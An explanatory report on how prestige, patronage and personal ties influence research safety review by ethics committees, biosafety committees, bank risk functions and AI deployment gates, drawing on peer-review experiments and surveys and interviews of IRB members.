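# How Seniority and Informal Networks Affect Research Safety Review

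## What is research safety review, and how can rank and personal ties affect it?

In research safety review, people who are not doing a piece of risky work formally decide whether it may start, continue or reach the public. Universities and hospitals review experiments on people and work with altered organisms in this way, banks review large trading positions, and AI companies review new models. Institutions use separate reviewers because people who want the work to go ahead are badly placed to judge its dangers. But reviewers tend to share an employer, profession or funder with the applicant, and they may later need the applicant's good opinion.

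How much rank and personal ties can change a decision depends partly on who appoints the reviewers, what they can block and who can overrule them. These arrangements differ a good deal among four kinds of review.

### Four kinds of review

An institutional review board (IRB) is the US committee that must approve research on human subjects. Most other countries call it a research ethics committee. Many hospitals had such boards before the US Public Health Service began to require them in 1966, and the early ones seem to have been lenient. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1969 survey in which 34% of 300 biomedical boards had never modified or rejected a project.

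The current rules are in Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online in the eCFR. Section 46.107 requires a board to have at least five members. At least one must come from a scientific field, at least one must come from outside science, and at least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who has one. A member with a "conflicting interest" in a project may take part in its review only by giving the board information. The section does not specify who picks the members. In practice the institution usually does, and four members of a five-member board may be its own employees.

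An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions. Under section 46.112, officials of the institution, such as a dean, may turn down a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that an IRB has not approved. The eCFR's *Review by institution*, section 56.112 of Title 21, applies the same rule to trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

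An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews an institution's work with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together in the laboratory) and, at many institutions, with dangerous pathogens. Its rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines, which institutions must follow as a condition of NIH funding. An IBC must have at least five members, including at least two who have no other affiliation with the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. For most work that poses a real hazard, the investigator may not begin until the committee has approved it.

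The institution sets up the committee. At UNT Health, a health sciences university in Texas, the vice president for research appoints members to three-year terms and can reappoint them. The Guidelines make the institution "ultimately responsible" for the committee's effectiveness, but their provisions on the institution and the committee contain no counterpart to section 46.112. The rule against starting work without approval has much the same effect on paper, but no sentence states that a vice president must accept a refusal as final.

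NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy, published in August, that may soon replace the Guidelines. The draft keeps the two unaffiliated members but would let one member, or a few, approve lower-risk work on the committee's behalf. The current Guidelines do not permit this, according to a table of the changes in NIH (2026).

A company's risk function is the staff who measure and limit the risks its business units take, headed by the chief risk officer (CRO). Banks have developed this arrangement furthest. The chief executive usually picks the CRO, often with the board's consent. The CRO's staff can cap a trading desk's positions or delay a new product, but the business unit can appeal to the chief executive or the board, who can normally overrule them. A bank makes money by taking risks, so its directors make the final decision on how much risk to take.

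AI companies have the newest form of research safety review. A deployment gate bars a company from releasing a model, or using it further, until someone has assessed its safety and someone has accepted the assessment. Where the gate exists only in company policy, the company chooses both the assessors and the person who accepts their work, and its leaders can overrule them on terms that vary from lab to lab. Some labs also bring in outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test their models or examine their safety practices. An auditor is an outside evaluator that checks the lab against a stated standard. The lab usually chooses these organisations and decides how much they may see. They can report their findings but usually cannot block a release.

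### Prestige, patronage and informal lobbying

Prestige is standing that makes others defer to a person's judgment, whatever the merits of the case. For example, an IRB member might notice that a drug trial has no plan for stopping early if patients get worse. If the applicant is the country's best-known cardiologist, the member may assume the cardiologist has already thought of this and not ask.

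Patronage is power over another person's job, funding or career that gives that person a reason to comply. For example, a lecturer on a biosafety committee might have doubts about her head of department's virus project but vote to approve it because he will write her tenure report.

Informal lobbying is an attempt to change a review's outcome through private contact outside the review procedure. For example, a product director might call an evaluator the night before a report is due and ask whether "high risk" could be changed to "moderate".

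Of these people, only the product director did anything that a rule against interference could prohibit. The cardiologist may never learn that anyone held back, and the head of department made no threat. Recusal rules are also limited in scope. The current NIH Guidelines exclude a committee member who is or expects to be engaged in the project, or who has a direct financial interest in it. Neither condition applies to the lecturer, so she may vote. The draft policy would add "any other conflict of interest", which might cover her. Section 46.107 does not define "conflicting interest", so whether she would have one on an IRB is a matter of interpretation.

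Personal ties (friendship, marriage, a shared employer, mentorship, membership in the same small community) raise the same difficulty. A former student may simultaneously admire her old supervisor, depend on him for references and take his calls.

### Five routes of influence

Rank and personal ties can influence a review decision in five ways, listed here roughly from the hardest for an outsider to see to the easiest. The list is this report's own, not a standard classification.

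1. Deference in judgment. The reviewers have the facts and the power to refuse, but they give an eminent applicant, or a senior colleague on the committee, the benefit of the doubt. The applicant's presence in the room may add to this. In a study of 61 institutions in the mid-1970s, which the National Academies also summarise, a quarter reported that investigators always attended the meetings on their own projects.

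2. Choice of reviewers. Someone who cannot change the reviewers' minds may be able to change the reviewers. When a US study runs at several sites, a single IRB generally reviews it for all of them, and the lead institution may propose which, subject to the funding agency's acceptance. For low-risk studies the IRB's chair can review the proposal alone or hand it to an experienced member. Under the eCFR's section 46.110 that lone reviewer may approve the study but may not refuse it; a refusal takes a full meeting. The rule protects applicants from one hostile reviewer, and it also means that one indulgent reviewer is enough.

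3. Control of what reviewers see. Most reviewers work from documents that the applicant wrote. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) builds this into the procedure. It covers, among other things, federally funded experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The investigator and a review committee at the investigator's own institution together write the assessment of risks and benefits, and an independent national body then relies on that assessment in giving its advice. The institution's committee must have at least five members, none with a conflict of interest, but its co-author wants the money.

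4. Routing work around review. An applicant can describe a project so that it falls outside the rules, or split it, or take it elsewhere. Under the same policy, investigators themselves first declare whether their work falls within the definition of dangerous research. The institution certifies the application, the funding agency checks the declaration, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. Section 46.112 leaves a smaller gap. It requires approval by "an IRB", and on its face a second board's approval would satisfy it after a first board had refused.

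5. Override or retaliation. An override is a decision by someone with authority over the reviewers to proceed against their finding. Retaliation comes afterwards and works on the next case: the member who voted no does not get another term, and her colleagues notice. The federal rules on IRB membership and procedure forbid the override but do not restrict an institution's power to drop a member. Some institutions try to fill the gap. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Independence of the University's IRB*, a policy of 2024, invites board members and staff to report attempts at undue influence to the vice president for research and innovation, who can step in at once to halt them. That is some help against a pushy professor. It is much less help if the pressure comes from the vice president.

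### A worked example of deference

Deference can look harmless, because every reviewer still reads the file. Some arithmetic shows what it can cost. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose that five reviewers each have an even chance of catching a certain fault in a proposal, and that they judge independently. The chance that all five miss it is one half multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 32. At least one of them therefore catches it about 97% of the time. Now suppose that in 60% of cases all five follow one senior colleague among them. In those cases the panel is worth a single reviewer and catches the fault half the time. Over all cases, detection is

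0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.97 ≈ 0.69.

Detection falls from about 97% to about 69%, so about ten times as many faults slip through. Enlarging the panel to ten reviewers with the same habit would raise detection only to 70%, because the extra five add nothing whenever everyone follows the senior colleague. A senior colleague who catches 80% of faults helps more, raising the panel's rate to about 87%, but five ordinary reviewers who think for themselves still do better.

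The example overstates how well committees catch faults, because it counts a fault as caught once a single reviewer notices it. An IRB approves a study by a majority of the members present, so a lone objector has to persuade others. If the five independent reviewers voted without talking, a majority would spot the fault only half the time. Most of the benefit of having five reviewers therefore depends on the one who noticed the fault being willing to speak and the others being willing to listen, and rank affects both.

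Real reviewers also share blind spots unrelated to deference. In a 1982 study that the National Academies describe, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three flawed protocols to IRBs at major universities. Twenty-two boards took part, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. An observer also can't infer much from agreement among reviewers. At one teaching hospital in the 1980s, the board decided unanimously in 97% of cases and refused none of 168 new protocols over a year. Its members could have produced that record by each thinking hard or by following the chair.

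### Open and informal overrides

Overriding the reviewers' finding is sometimes justified, because reviewers can be too cautious and some decisions depend on benefits that they have no mandate to weigh. An override is legitimate when someone with the authority to make it does so openly, gives reasons and takes responsibility for the result, and when the reviewers' finding stays on the record.

Some review is advisory by design, so decision-makers can disregard it. Under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, the independent body only recommends, and the funding agency decides. The body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, though it may withhold sensitive details. An earlier bill, the Risky Research Review Act, proposed a nine-member board whose decisions on funding high-risk life sciences research would bind the agencies, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-264*.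 A binding board is harder to disregard, but it leaves nobody else clearly answerable when it gets a case wrong, and it gives anyone who wants a different result a strong reason to try to influence its members.

An informal override leaves no such record. For example, a vice president might call the committee's chair, who brings the project back at the next meeting, and the file then shows an ordinary approval. Section 46.112 may encourage this, because an official who wants a refused study to go ahead cannot lawfully override the refusal and must get a committee to approve it. Much of this contact is proper. An IRB must give written reasons for a refusal and let the investigator respond, and a revised protocol may well deserve a different answer.

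A reader cannot always tell the two apart from the paperwork. IRB minutes must record the vote and summarise any disputed issue, and the board must keep its correspondence with investigators. For biosafety committees, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page states that institutions must post the minutes of every meeting since June 1, 2025 on a public website. But a telephone call between two colleagues will not appear in any of these records unless one of them mentions it.

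## Do reviewers go easier on eminent people and on people they know?

Reviewers of papers, grants and promotions go easier on both eminent people and people they know, though the size of the effect varies a good deal between studies. Peer review is a convenient place to measure the effect because a researcher can send the same text to hundreds of reviewers and change only the name on it.

### One paper under different names

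Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so the employer's name could not favour either. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The table covers the 313 reviewers who agreed to take part before they saw any name.

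| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on every question in the journal's form, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Patronage and personal ties are unlikely explanations, because few of the reviewers can have known Smith, and the authors never learned who wrote which report and so couldn't return a favour. Huber and colleagues attribute the result to the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person makes people judge everything else about them more favourably.

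The gap of 43 percentage points in the rejection rate is hard to explain if reviewers were mostly judging what is on the page, because the text was the same and Smith and Inoua were both real authors. A reviewer could defend some of the difference. A laureate's papers are probably better than average, and a busy reader who can't check every step might reasonably give weight to the author's record. The experiment had no independent measure of the paper's quality, so it can't show which group of reviewers judged it most accurately.

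An earlier experiment used a manuscript with known errors, so reviewers' accuracy could be partly checked. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) describes how Kanu Okike and his colleagues made up a manuscript about communication and safety during surgery and planted five subtle errors in it. They listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers who completed the review, 62 saw those names. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The two groups did not differ in how many errors they found.

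The reviewers who knew the names seem to have read about as carefully as the others but forgiven more. An IRB member might similarly notice a gap in a famous cardiologist's trial plan and let it go. If this is the usual pattern, telling safety reviewers to read more closely won't help much. But the experiment was small and took place at a single orthopaedic journal, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in detection.

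In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared two kinds of review across a whole computer science conference. Each submission went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers (single-blind review) and two who could not (double-blind review). Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. So if a famous author's paper had a 50% chance of a favourable recommendation from a double-blind reviewer, it would have about a 62% chance from a single-blind reviewer. For a top company's paper, the chance would rise from 50% to about 68%.

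Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want to read, which complicates these estimates. Those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from the top institutions, so some may have been keener on those papers from the start. *The role of author identities in peer review* also points to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. The experiment stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers with one another, so it doesn't show whether discussion shrinks or enlarges the effect of a name.

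Names can therefore change who reviews a paper as well as what the reviewers conclude. This also happened in Huber, Inoua and colleagues' *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, where 38.5% of those who replied to an invitation bearing Smith's name agreed to review, compared with 28.5% for Inoua's. Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they agreed judged the paper less harshly than those who learned his name later, which offset part of the penalty.

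Other experiments give less clear results. Rebecca Blank's trial at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Showing their names significantly helped authors at middling institutions, but not those at the very top. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from invented institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three. They rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But reviewers disagree so often that some of those papers might have been rejected even under their real authors' names. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* reports a more recent experiment on conference abstracts.

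The size of the Nobel effect is therefore a poor guide to what a respected professor can expect, because Smith is extremely famous and the experiment used one paper in one field. For researchers of ordinary eminence, an advantage about the size of the one found in the conference experiment is more plausible, though even that may be too high in some settings.

### Supervisors, colleagues and acquaintances

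Experiments with names don't measure the effects of friendship or obligation. To study those, researchers have to find out which members of a real committee knew the applicants. Wennerås and Wold did this for Swedish medical grants in 1997, and Sandström and Hällsten returned to the subject in 2008. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* reports that success rates for such grants were about 15% higher when committee members had a personal affiliation with the applicant. This gap could arise without favoritism, because good scientists tend to work near other good scientists, some of whom sit on committees, and so connected applicants may write better proposals.

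*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) gets around the problem by using Spain's promotion system of 2002 to 2006. Anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a public university first had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven. After the list of candidates closed, ministry officials drew the committee members at random from a drum containing one ball for each eligible professor in the discipline.

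Suppose that two candidates each have a former supervisor among the eligible professors, and the lottery puts only one of those supervisors on a committee. The draw doesn't depend on anything about the candidates, so across thousands of such cases the two groups should be equally good, even in ways that a committee can see but a researcher's data don't record. If candidates whose supervisor was drawn pass more often, the supervisor's presence is the cause. The comparison has to be between candidates who had the same chance of drawing an acquaintance, since well-connected candidates know more of the eligible professors. Professors could also have undone the randomization by resigning, but officials replaced only about 2% of those drawn.

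The data cover 967 exams and more than 31,000 applications, with roughly ten candidates for each position. A supervisor or co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chance of promotion by 78%, about as much as a research record one standard deviation better. A colleague from the same university raised it by 35%, and a weak tie, such as someone who had once sat with the candidate on a thesis committee, by 19%. A candidate who would otherwise have had a 10% chance would have had a chance of about 18% with a supervisor or co-author on the committee, 13.5% with a colleague, and 12% with a weak tie.

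The advantage may reflect favouritism, but an evaluator who knows a candidate may also know that the candidate is better than the file suggests. To test this, Zinovyeva and Bagues followed the successful candidates for five years. Those who had passed with a weak tie on the committee went on to publish more than other successful candidates, so the acquaintance probably did give evaluators useful information. Those who had passed with a supervisor, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker research records than other successful candidates, both before and after the exam. Perhaps the evaluators valued something that publications miss, such as a willingness to help others, but Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this explains such a large advantage. In the published version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) conclude that bias outweighs the evaluators' extra information when ties are close, and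 that weaker ties may improve selection.

Bramoullé's reanalysis of the Spanish data reached a compatible answer by a different method, using only information on record at the time of promotion. If evaluators have private information about the candidates they know, their decisions on those candidates should look more random to an outsider who sees only the file. If evaluators are simply doing favours, they should hold those candidates to a lower standard. The reanalysis found both patterns.

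Spain's recusal rule made almost no difference. The law required evaluators to step aside for reasons that included a well-known friendship, but it relied on each professor to report the connection. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own doctoral students, and 22 of them resigned, about the same proportion as among evaluators in general.

### Bias and expertise in the same reviewer

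The strongest case for keeping connected reviewers comes from NIH, where committees of working scientists score grant applications. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years, so her measure captures closeness of subject. NIH already barred co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on an application, so the ties that caused harm in Spain are mostly absent from her data.

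Li's comparison relied on the fact that NIH committees have both permanent and temporary members. Permanent members serve for four years and typically review eight to ten applications per meeting. Temporary members come in to review one or two, so they have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants looked nearly identical on paper, but differed in how much influence the members doing related research had on the committee.

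She also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. NIH applicants usually submit work that is already well under way, so they often publish it even without the grant. Li matched the title of each application to papers that the applicant published around the time of the review, and counted the citations those papers later received. She could then estimate an equation which, without its control variables, looks like this:

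chance of funding = a + bR + cQ + dRQ

Here R is closeness to permanent members and Q is quality. If reviewers are biased towards their own subject, they favour all applicants close to them equally, whatever the quality of the work, and b is positive. If their expertise makes them better judges of their own subject, quality affects funding more among applicants close to them, and d is positive.

Li found that reviewers favored applicants close to them and were also better at judging those applicants' quality. Each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by about half a percentage point for reasons unrelated to quality, against an average chance of 21.4%. This was the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. An increase in quality equivalent to 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points for an applicant with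 no close permanent member, and by 1.09 points for an applicant with one. A weak applicant could therefore be hurt by having a reviewer from the same field, who was more likely to see the weakness.

Li then worked out whom the committees would have funded if they had treated close applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. Expertise therefore outweighed bias only narrowly, and in the abstract of the published paper, Li (2017) writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The differences in skill between committees were much larger. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications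 were less likely to be funded.

Citations are a debatable measure. If scientists cite well-known colleagues partly because they are well known, a biased funding decision will look justified afterwards. Li recognised this problem, and her comparison of permanent with temporary members reduces it, because both groups of applicants had the same number of admirers on the committee. The comparison doesn't correct for a prejudice that the whole field shares.

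Together, the Spanish and American results suggest that supervisors, co-authors and colleagues should stay out of the decision, but that people who merely know the subject well should take part, even if they tend to favor work on it. Some evidence suggests that this favoritism depends on knowing whose work it is. The abstract of *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose own work was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations.

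Eminent reviewers can also be useful. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied Italy's national qualification system, which also draws its committees at random. Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was a standard deviation stronger cut candidates' chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 37%. The candidates who qualified went on to better careers, while those rejected did not, so the stronger committees were choosing better as well as being stricter. Members who served with a distinguished colleague adopted similar standards and wrote longer reports. Following the most senior member therefore doesn't always make a committee worse, and in Italy the member others followed tended to be the strict one. But each evaluator there had to vote and write a report individually, which many safety committees don't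 require.

### From merit to hazard

The reviewers in all of these studies were judging whether a paper, a proposal or a person was good enough, whereas a safety reviewer judges whether someone could get hurt. An eminent author's record is decent evidence of merit but weaker evidence of safety, because reviewers can't tell much from a long list of publications about how a laboratory handles its waste or trains new staff. Deference should therefore be harder to defend in safety review than in peer review, though it is not necessarily less common.

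Favouritism may be more common on safety committees than on the Spanish committees. The Spanish committees had a fixed number of posts, so a favour to one candidate came at the expense of another, who might complain. A safety committee has no quota, so if it approves a famous colleague's protocol without proper scrutiny, no rival loses a place and nobody has an immediate reason to object. However, reviewers may be more careful when a mistake could injure a patient or infect a technician than when it could let through a mediocre finance paper. We can only guess which effect is stronger.

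Li's trade-off applies even less directly to safety review. A funding agency can accept a few bad grants if the average is high, and her 3% figure is a loss in average output. A safety committee exists largely to catch the rare project that goes badly wrong, and average citations don't measure that risk. Specialist knowledge might be far more useful to a safety committee, because only a handful of people may understand how a particular virus behaves, but one indulgent specialist might also do more harm.

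In Spain, having one colleague among the seven evaluators raised a candidate's chances by a third. This is the most troubling finding for local review, where most of the committee may work for the same institution as the applicant.

A direct test on safety reviewers would not be hard to design. Researchers could repeat Goldman and Katz's 1982 study of flawed protocols, with an eminent investigator's name on half the copies and an unknown investigator's name on the rest. Counting the flaws each board raised, separately from its decision, would show whether prestige affects how many flaws reviewers notice or only how they respond to them.

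### What blinding can fix

The obvious remedy for prestige bias is to hide names from reviewers, and experiments give it reasonable support. Huber and colleagues regard it as a minimum requirement for unbiased review. *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* reports that hiding authors' identities reduced bias in a randomised trial by the British Ecological Society. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found newcomers under-represented at those that show reviewers the authors' names, though conferences that choose blinding may differ in other ways. However, a large field study by Tim Pleskac and three colleagues, described in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), compared the two kinds of review on submissions to one conference and found the effect on fairness more complicated than many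 people expect.

Blinding also works least well for eminent authors, whose names are the most likely to influence reviewers. Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost, whose work Tomkins and colleagues cite, built software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time. For authors with at least 100 earlier publications, it succeeded about 80% of the time. A human reviewer who knows the field may recognize an author from only the topic and the first few references. Anonymity also keeps reviewers from judging whether an author has a conflict of interest. The American Economic Association cited both problems when it announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review.

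These difficulties are much worse when the committee belongs to the applicant's own institution. A journal can choose reviewers from all over the world, but a university may have only one high-containment laboratory, so the room number on the form can identify the applicant. The committee also has legitimate reasons to ask who will do the work, since a procedure that is safe in experienced hands may be dangerous in a beginner's. And if the investigator comes to the meeting to answer questions, as often happened at IRBs in the 1970s, the review cannot be anonymous.

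An institution could partly blind the review by sending a redacted protocol to a specialist elsewhere and asking for a written list of hazards before the local committee meets. The committee members would still know whose project it was, but they would have to explain why they had set aside any concern raised by a specialist who didn't know.

Even perfect blinding of the file would not prevent patronage. The lecturer on the biosafety committee would still recognise her head of department's virus project from its title, and he would know that she had been at the meeting.

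## What pressure do members of ethics committees report?

In a 2014 survey, one in ten IRB members at US medical schools and teaching hospitals said they had felt pressure from their institution to approve a study, down from nearly one in five in 2005. Interviews with board members suggest that institutional pressure is only part of the problem, because members also review the work of friends and superiors and want to stay on good terms with investigators.

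### Two national surveys

Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues ran both surveys, mainly to find out how board members handle their ties to industry. The 2005 survey went to 893 members at 100 academic institutions, and about two-thirds replied. The 2014 survey went to a random sample of 1,016 members at 115 medical schools and teaching hospitals. The physician-run news service 2 Minute Medicine reports a 68.5% response rate for it, but The Rheumatologist reports 493 replies, which is 48.5% of the sample. The researchers presumably excluded about 300 people as ineligible when they calculated the higher rate.

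The table combines figures from 2 Minute Medicine and Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015). The 2005 figure for voting comes from *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure*.

| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **All respondents** | | |
| Had a relationship with industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
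| Felt pressure from the institution to approve a protocol | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Thought another member had failed to disclose a tie properly | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| **Respondents with a conflict of interest** | | |
| Disclosed it to the board | 55% | 80% |
| Always left the room for the discussion | 38% | 68% |
| Took part in the review or voted anyway | about a third | 25% |

Members became much more likely to disclose conflicts and leave the room. The share with industry ties did not change significantly, and neither did the share who voted despite a conflict, which federal rules forbid. Since 80% disclosed their conflicts and 25% voted, at least a few members must have done both. Some may not have known the rules, since 32% of respondents in 2014 could not say whether their board had a policy on conflicts.

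The voting figure is based on few people. In 2005, about 15% of respondents had reviewed a protocol from a company they had ties to, according to *Evaluate conflicts of interest both among investigators and IRB members*. If the share was similar in 2014, about 75 respondents had a conflict and fewer than 20 of them voted. With groups that small, the fall in the share who voted, from a third to a quarter, could easily be chance, so the surveys can't show whether voting habits improved.

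Industry ties don't always favour approval. In the 2014 survey, 14% of respondents said they had seen a protocol presented with a bias against industry, and 8% said they had seen one presented with a bias in its favour.

The question about institutional pressure is the most relevant to patronage, but the answers are hard to interpret because they don't show who applied the pressure or whether the board gave in. On a board of 15, 10% would be one or two members, though chairs probably face more pressure than other members, and some institutions more than others. A member who trusts a famous cardiologist would feel no pressure and would answer no.

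### Reviewing friends, rivals and superiors

In *Members of the Same Club* (2011), Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, asked about personal ties as well as industry money. He contacted the leaders of 60 IRBs, choosing every fourth institution from a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding. He interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions for about two hours each. They were 28 chairs or co-chairs, 11 directors and administrators, and seven other members.

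One co-chair said that when an investigator came in to explain his study, the meeting felt like a "locker room". She doubted that her board was as strict with friends and long-standing colleagues as a regional board of strangers would be. Members may also want a project to fail if the applicant is a competitor. Klitzman warns that the two biases may not cancel out, because one may outweigh the other at any given time.

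Boards often let members decide whether to recuse themselves. On one board, a resident (a doctor still in training) reviewed protocols from his own department and told its senior doctors what he thought was wrong. Colleagues warned him that the department might resent this and said he could recuse himself, but he carried on. A scientist who had just joined another board was appalled by a colleague's protocol but would not raise it with him outside the meeting. The interviewee who told Klitzman about this thought the colleague probably wouldn't have listened.

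Some boards keep reviewers' names from investigators to reduce this kind of friction. One director instead removed 12 members, most of whom did not want to talk to investigators before meetings. He wanted researchers' good will, but he let members stay anonymous when reviewing a friend or close colleague. His changes may have made reviews quicker and clearer, but the remaining members could also see that they might lose their seats for avoiding contact with applicants.

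Excluding everyone with a tie would deprive boards of expertise, as it would at NIH. One of Klitzman's interviewees had a cardiologist on the board who consulted for all the relevant companies and so couldn't review their studies, which left nobody on the board who knew the field. Another board let a member stay while it discussed his research group's protocols. He could explain why it made sense to give healthy people a particular drug, and the co-chair said the board was still "pretty tough" on the group.

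### Pressure from the institution

Pressure from an institution's leaders often began with complaints from investigators. Interviewees in *The Ethics Police?* (Klitzman, 2011) describe investigators who blamed the IRB for delays and complained to leaders, who then pressed the board to go faster or sent studies to a commercial board instead. One chair thought his board was reasonably quick and that the contracts office and other reviewers were causing much of the delay, but his institution started using a commercial board anyway. In such a case, the board is under pressure to decide favourably even if nobody asks it to, because it can see that it will lose work if investigators are unhappy.

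Institutions can also press for a study to be refused. At one university, health policy researchers wanted to use employees' health records to find out whether lower-paid staff had the same access to care as higher-paid staff. The president and administration blocked the study, citing confidentiality. The interviewee pointed out that the results could embarrass the university. The institution had the power to refuse the study, so the refusal violated no procedure.

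Members' rank sometimes protected a board from pressure. One interviewee said that investigators gave the board less trouble because its chair also headed a department. *IRB members in their own words*, which excerpts Klitzman's 2015 book, quotes a board leader who wanted researchers with "the respect of their colleagues" on the board. Such researchers are harder for a professor to bully, but they also have more colleagues to keep happy, and a department head on the board has power over any junior members from the same department.

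### Whose opinion carries a meeting

What members recall in interviews may differ from what happened in their meetings. Laura Stark, a sociologist and historian of medicine, observed university IRBs at work for her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that members judged the investigator as well as the study. They usually had only the paperwork to go on, so they took a careless application as a sign of a careless researcher. Members supported their recommendations by appealing to professional training, personal experience or published facts, and an opinion carried weight if the others accepted the speaker as an authority on that point. Boards also relied on their own past decisions, which probably helps established investigators because they are more likely to have had a similar study approved before.

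*From anonymity to “open doors”* (Klitzman, 2012) quotes a chair whose response to flawed protocols depended on the investigator's reputation. The chair usually answered a badly flawed protocol with a three-page letter that practically rewrote it. When an investigator known for sloppy submissions sent in another, the chair refused it and wrote half a page. Two investigators could therefore submit the same flawed protocol and one would get detailed help while the other got a refusal, although past sloppiness is reasonable evidence of how someone will run a trial.

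Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied IRB meetings at eight of the 25 US academic medical centres with the most NIH funding. They found that chairs and primary reviewers (the members assigned to study a protocol closely) contributed a great deal to discussions, while other members contributed little. They suggest that smaller boards might do the job equally well. Their finding also suggests that extra members may add little protection, as in the worked example of deference. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* adds that a few members often dominate because of authority, expertise or personality, but that silence may simply mean a proposal is straightforward.

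### Unaffiliated and lay members

An institution should have the least influence over board members from outside it, because it doesn't control their careers. But a board needs only one such member, who can also serve as its non-scientist. The board can vote without its unaffiliated member present, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

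Unaffiliated and non-scientist members often have little standing in practice. Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* describes an earlier survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 such members from 11 boards. 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education. According to *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, they still described their experience as generally positive and had served for more than eight years on average. The sample would not include people who had left early in frustration. Experience also varies between institutions. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that non-scientists on NIH's own boards felt that other members listened to them.

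Some members are outsiders in name only. One of Klitzman's interviewees had been her board's administrator and then its chair. She stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a small research company whose protocols the board reviewed. Another board valued its clergy partly because they promoted studies at church and helped recruit subjects. This work gave the clergy a stake in the research they were reviewing.

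For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed 17 meetings that unaffiliated members attended. These members were seldom primary reviewers, and when they served as second or third reviewers, they were less active than others in that role. They played a much larger part in discussing protocols not assigned to them, where they concentrated on the information the consent form gave subjects.

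Community members can have considerable influence over consent. One chair told Klitzman that his board would postpone a protocol if they found the consent form unclear. But a clearer form only helps subjects understand a danger. Reducing the danger requires someone to question the dose or the design, and a lone outsider with no scientific training and little orientation is poorly placed to do that when the applicant is a well-known investigator.

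### Too much power or too little?

Investigators tend to complain of the opposite, that IRBs have too much power. Boards can delay a study for months over wording, and different boards make different demands about the same protocol. When Klitzman did his interviews, investigators had no established way to appeal to an outside body. Some chose other topics to avoid the boards altogether. One interviewee said that nobody at their institution could do a naturalistic study of schoolyard bullying.

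Many of Klitzman's interviewees said they had little or no such power. They said they were only following regulations, and some felt besieged and disliked. Klitzman is not persuaded, because boards interpret the same regulations differently and so must be exercising discretion. But some interviews do suggest weakness. One administrator said that when investigators insisted they had sent paperwork that she knew they hadn't, she apologised for losing it and asked for another copy, because this got her the documents faster than arguing.

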